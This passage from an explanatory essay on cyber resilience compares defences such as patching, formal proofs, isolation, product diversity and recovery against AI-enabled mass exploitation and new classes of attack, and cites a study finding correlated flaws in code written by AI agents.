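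This would take time. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor names missing tools, high costs and low adoption as the barriers to formal verification, and expects AI to help with many of these problems but not all. If formal verification succeeded and everyone came to rely on the same proved library, an attack that violated the proof's assumptions could reach all of them at once.

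### Which defences help against which worry

| Defence | Against scaled exploitation | Against a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Closes flaws before attackers reach them | Helps only once a fix exists |
| Proofs and safer programming languages | Can remove whole known classes | No help if the attack breaks their assumptions |
| Research into hardware, with private warnings to manufacturers | Little help | May find the class before attackers do |
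| Isolation | Limits how far each break-in can spread | The same, unless the attack defeats the barrier |
| Diversity | Good against one shared flaw, weaker against a large stock of flaws | Good if the class affects only some designs |
| Recovery | Works however the attacker got in | Also works, but restored systems may still be vulnerable |

A government that can't decide which worry is greater has good reason to spend money on isolation, diversity and recovery, because they help against both. For a water company, the strongest form of isolation is to keep its pumps off all networks, which is much harder to defeat than a software barrier. But this prevents engineers from maintaining the pumps remotely.

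Using different products across essential services protects well against an attacker with one powerful discovery, but less well against one who can find flaws in nearly everything. Suppose a country relies on ten unrelated systems and an attacker wants to disable them all. With a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each system, the attacker has a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding one in all ten. If AI raises the chance for each system to 90 per cent, the chance for all ten is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

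Buying different products may also provide less diversity than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many of the versions had failures in common. The paper argues that a model tends to overlook the same kinds of flaws it creates, so a company that uses similar models to write, review and test its code loses much of the benefit of the separate checks. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. People who design important systems therefore need to check which AI models their suppliers use, as well as which products they sell.

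Recovery requires preparation, even though nobody needs to have foreseen the attack. A hospital with offline backups can rebuild its records after any kind of break-in, but if it restores the same vulnerable software, the attacker can return the next day. The hospital can usually patch an ordinary flaw before it reconnects, but a new class of flaw may have no patch for months. The hospital would then need a way to work without its usual computers, or with different ones, for much longer than most emergency plans assume. This preparation matters even more for electricity. Losing its computers for a month could be a catastrophe for a power company that needs them to keep the grid running, but may cause only expensive delays if its engineers have practised running the grid by hand.
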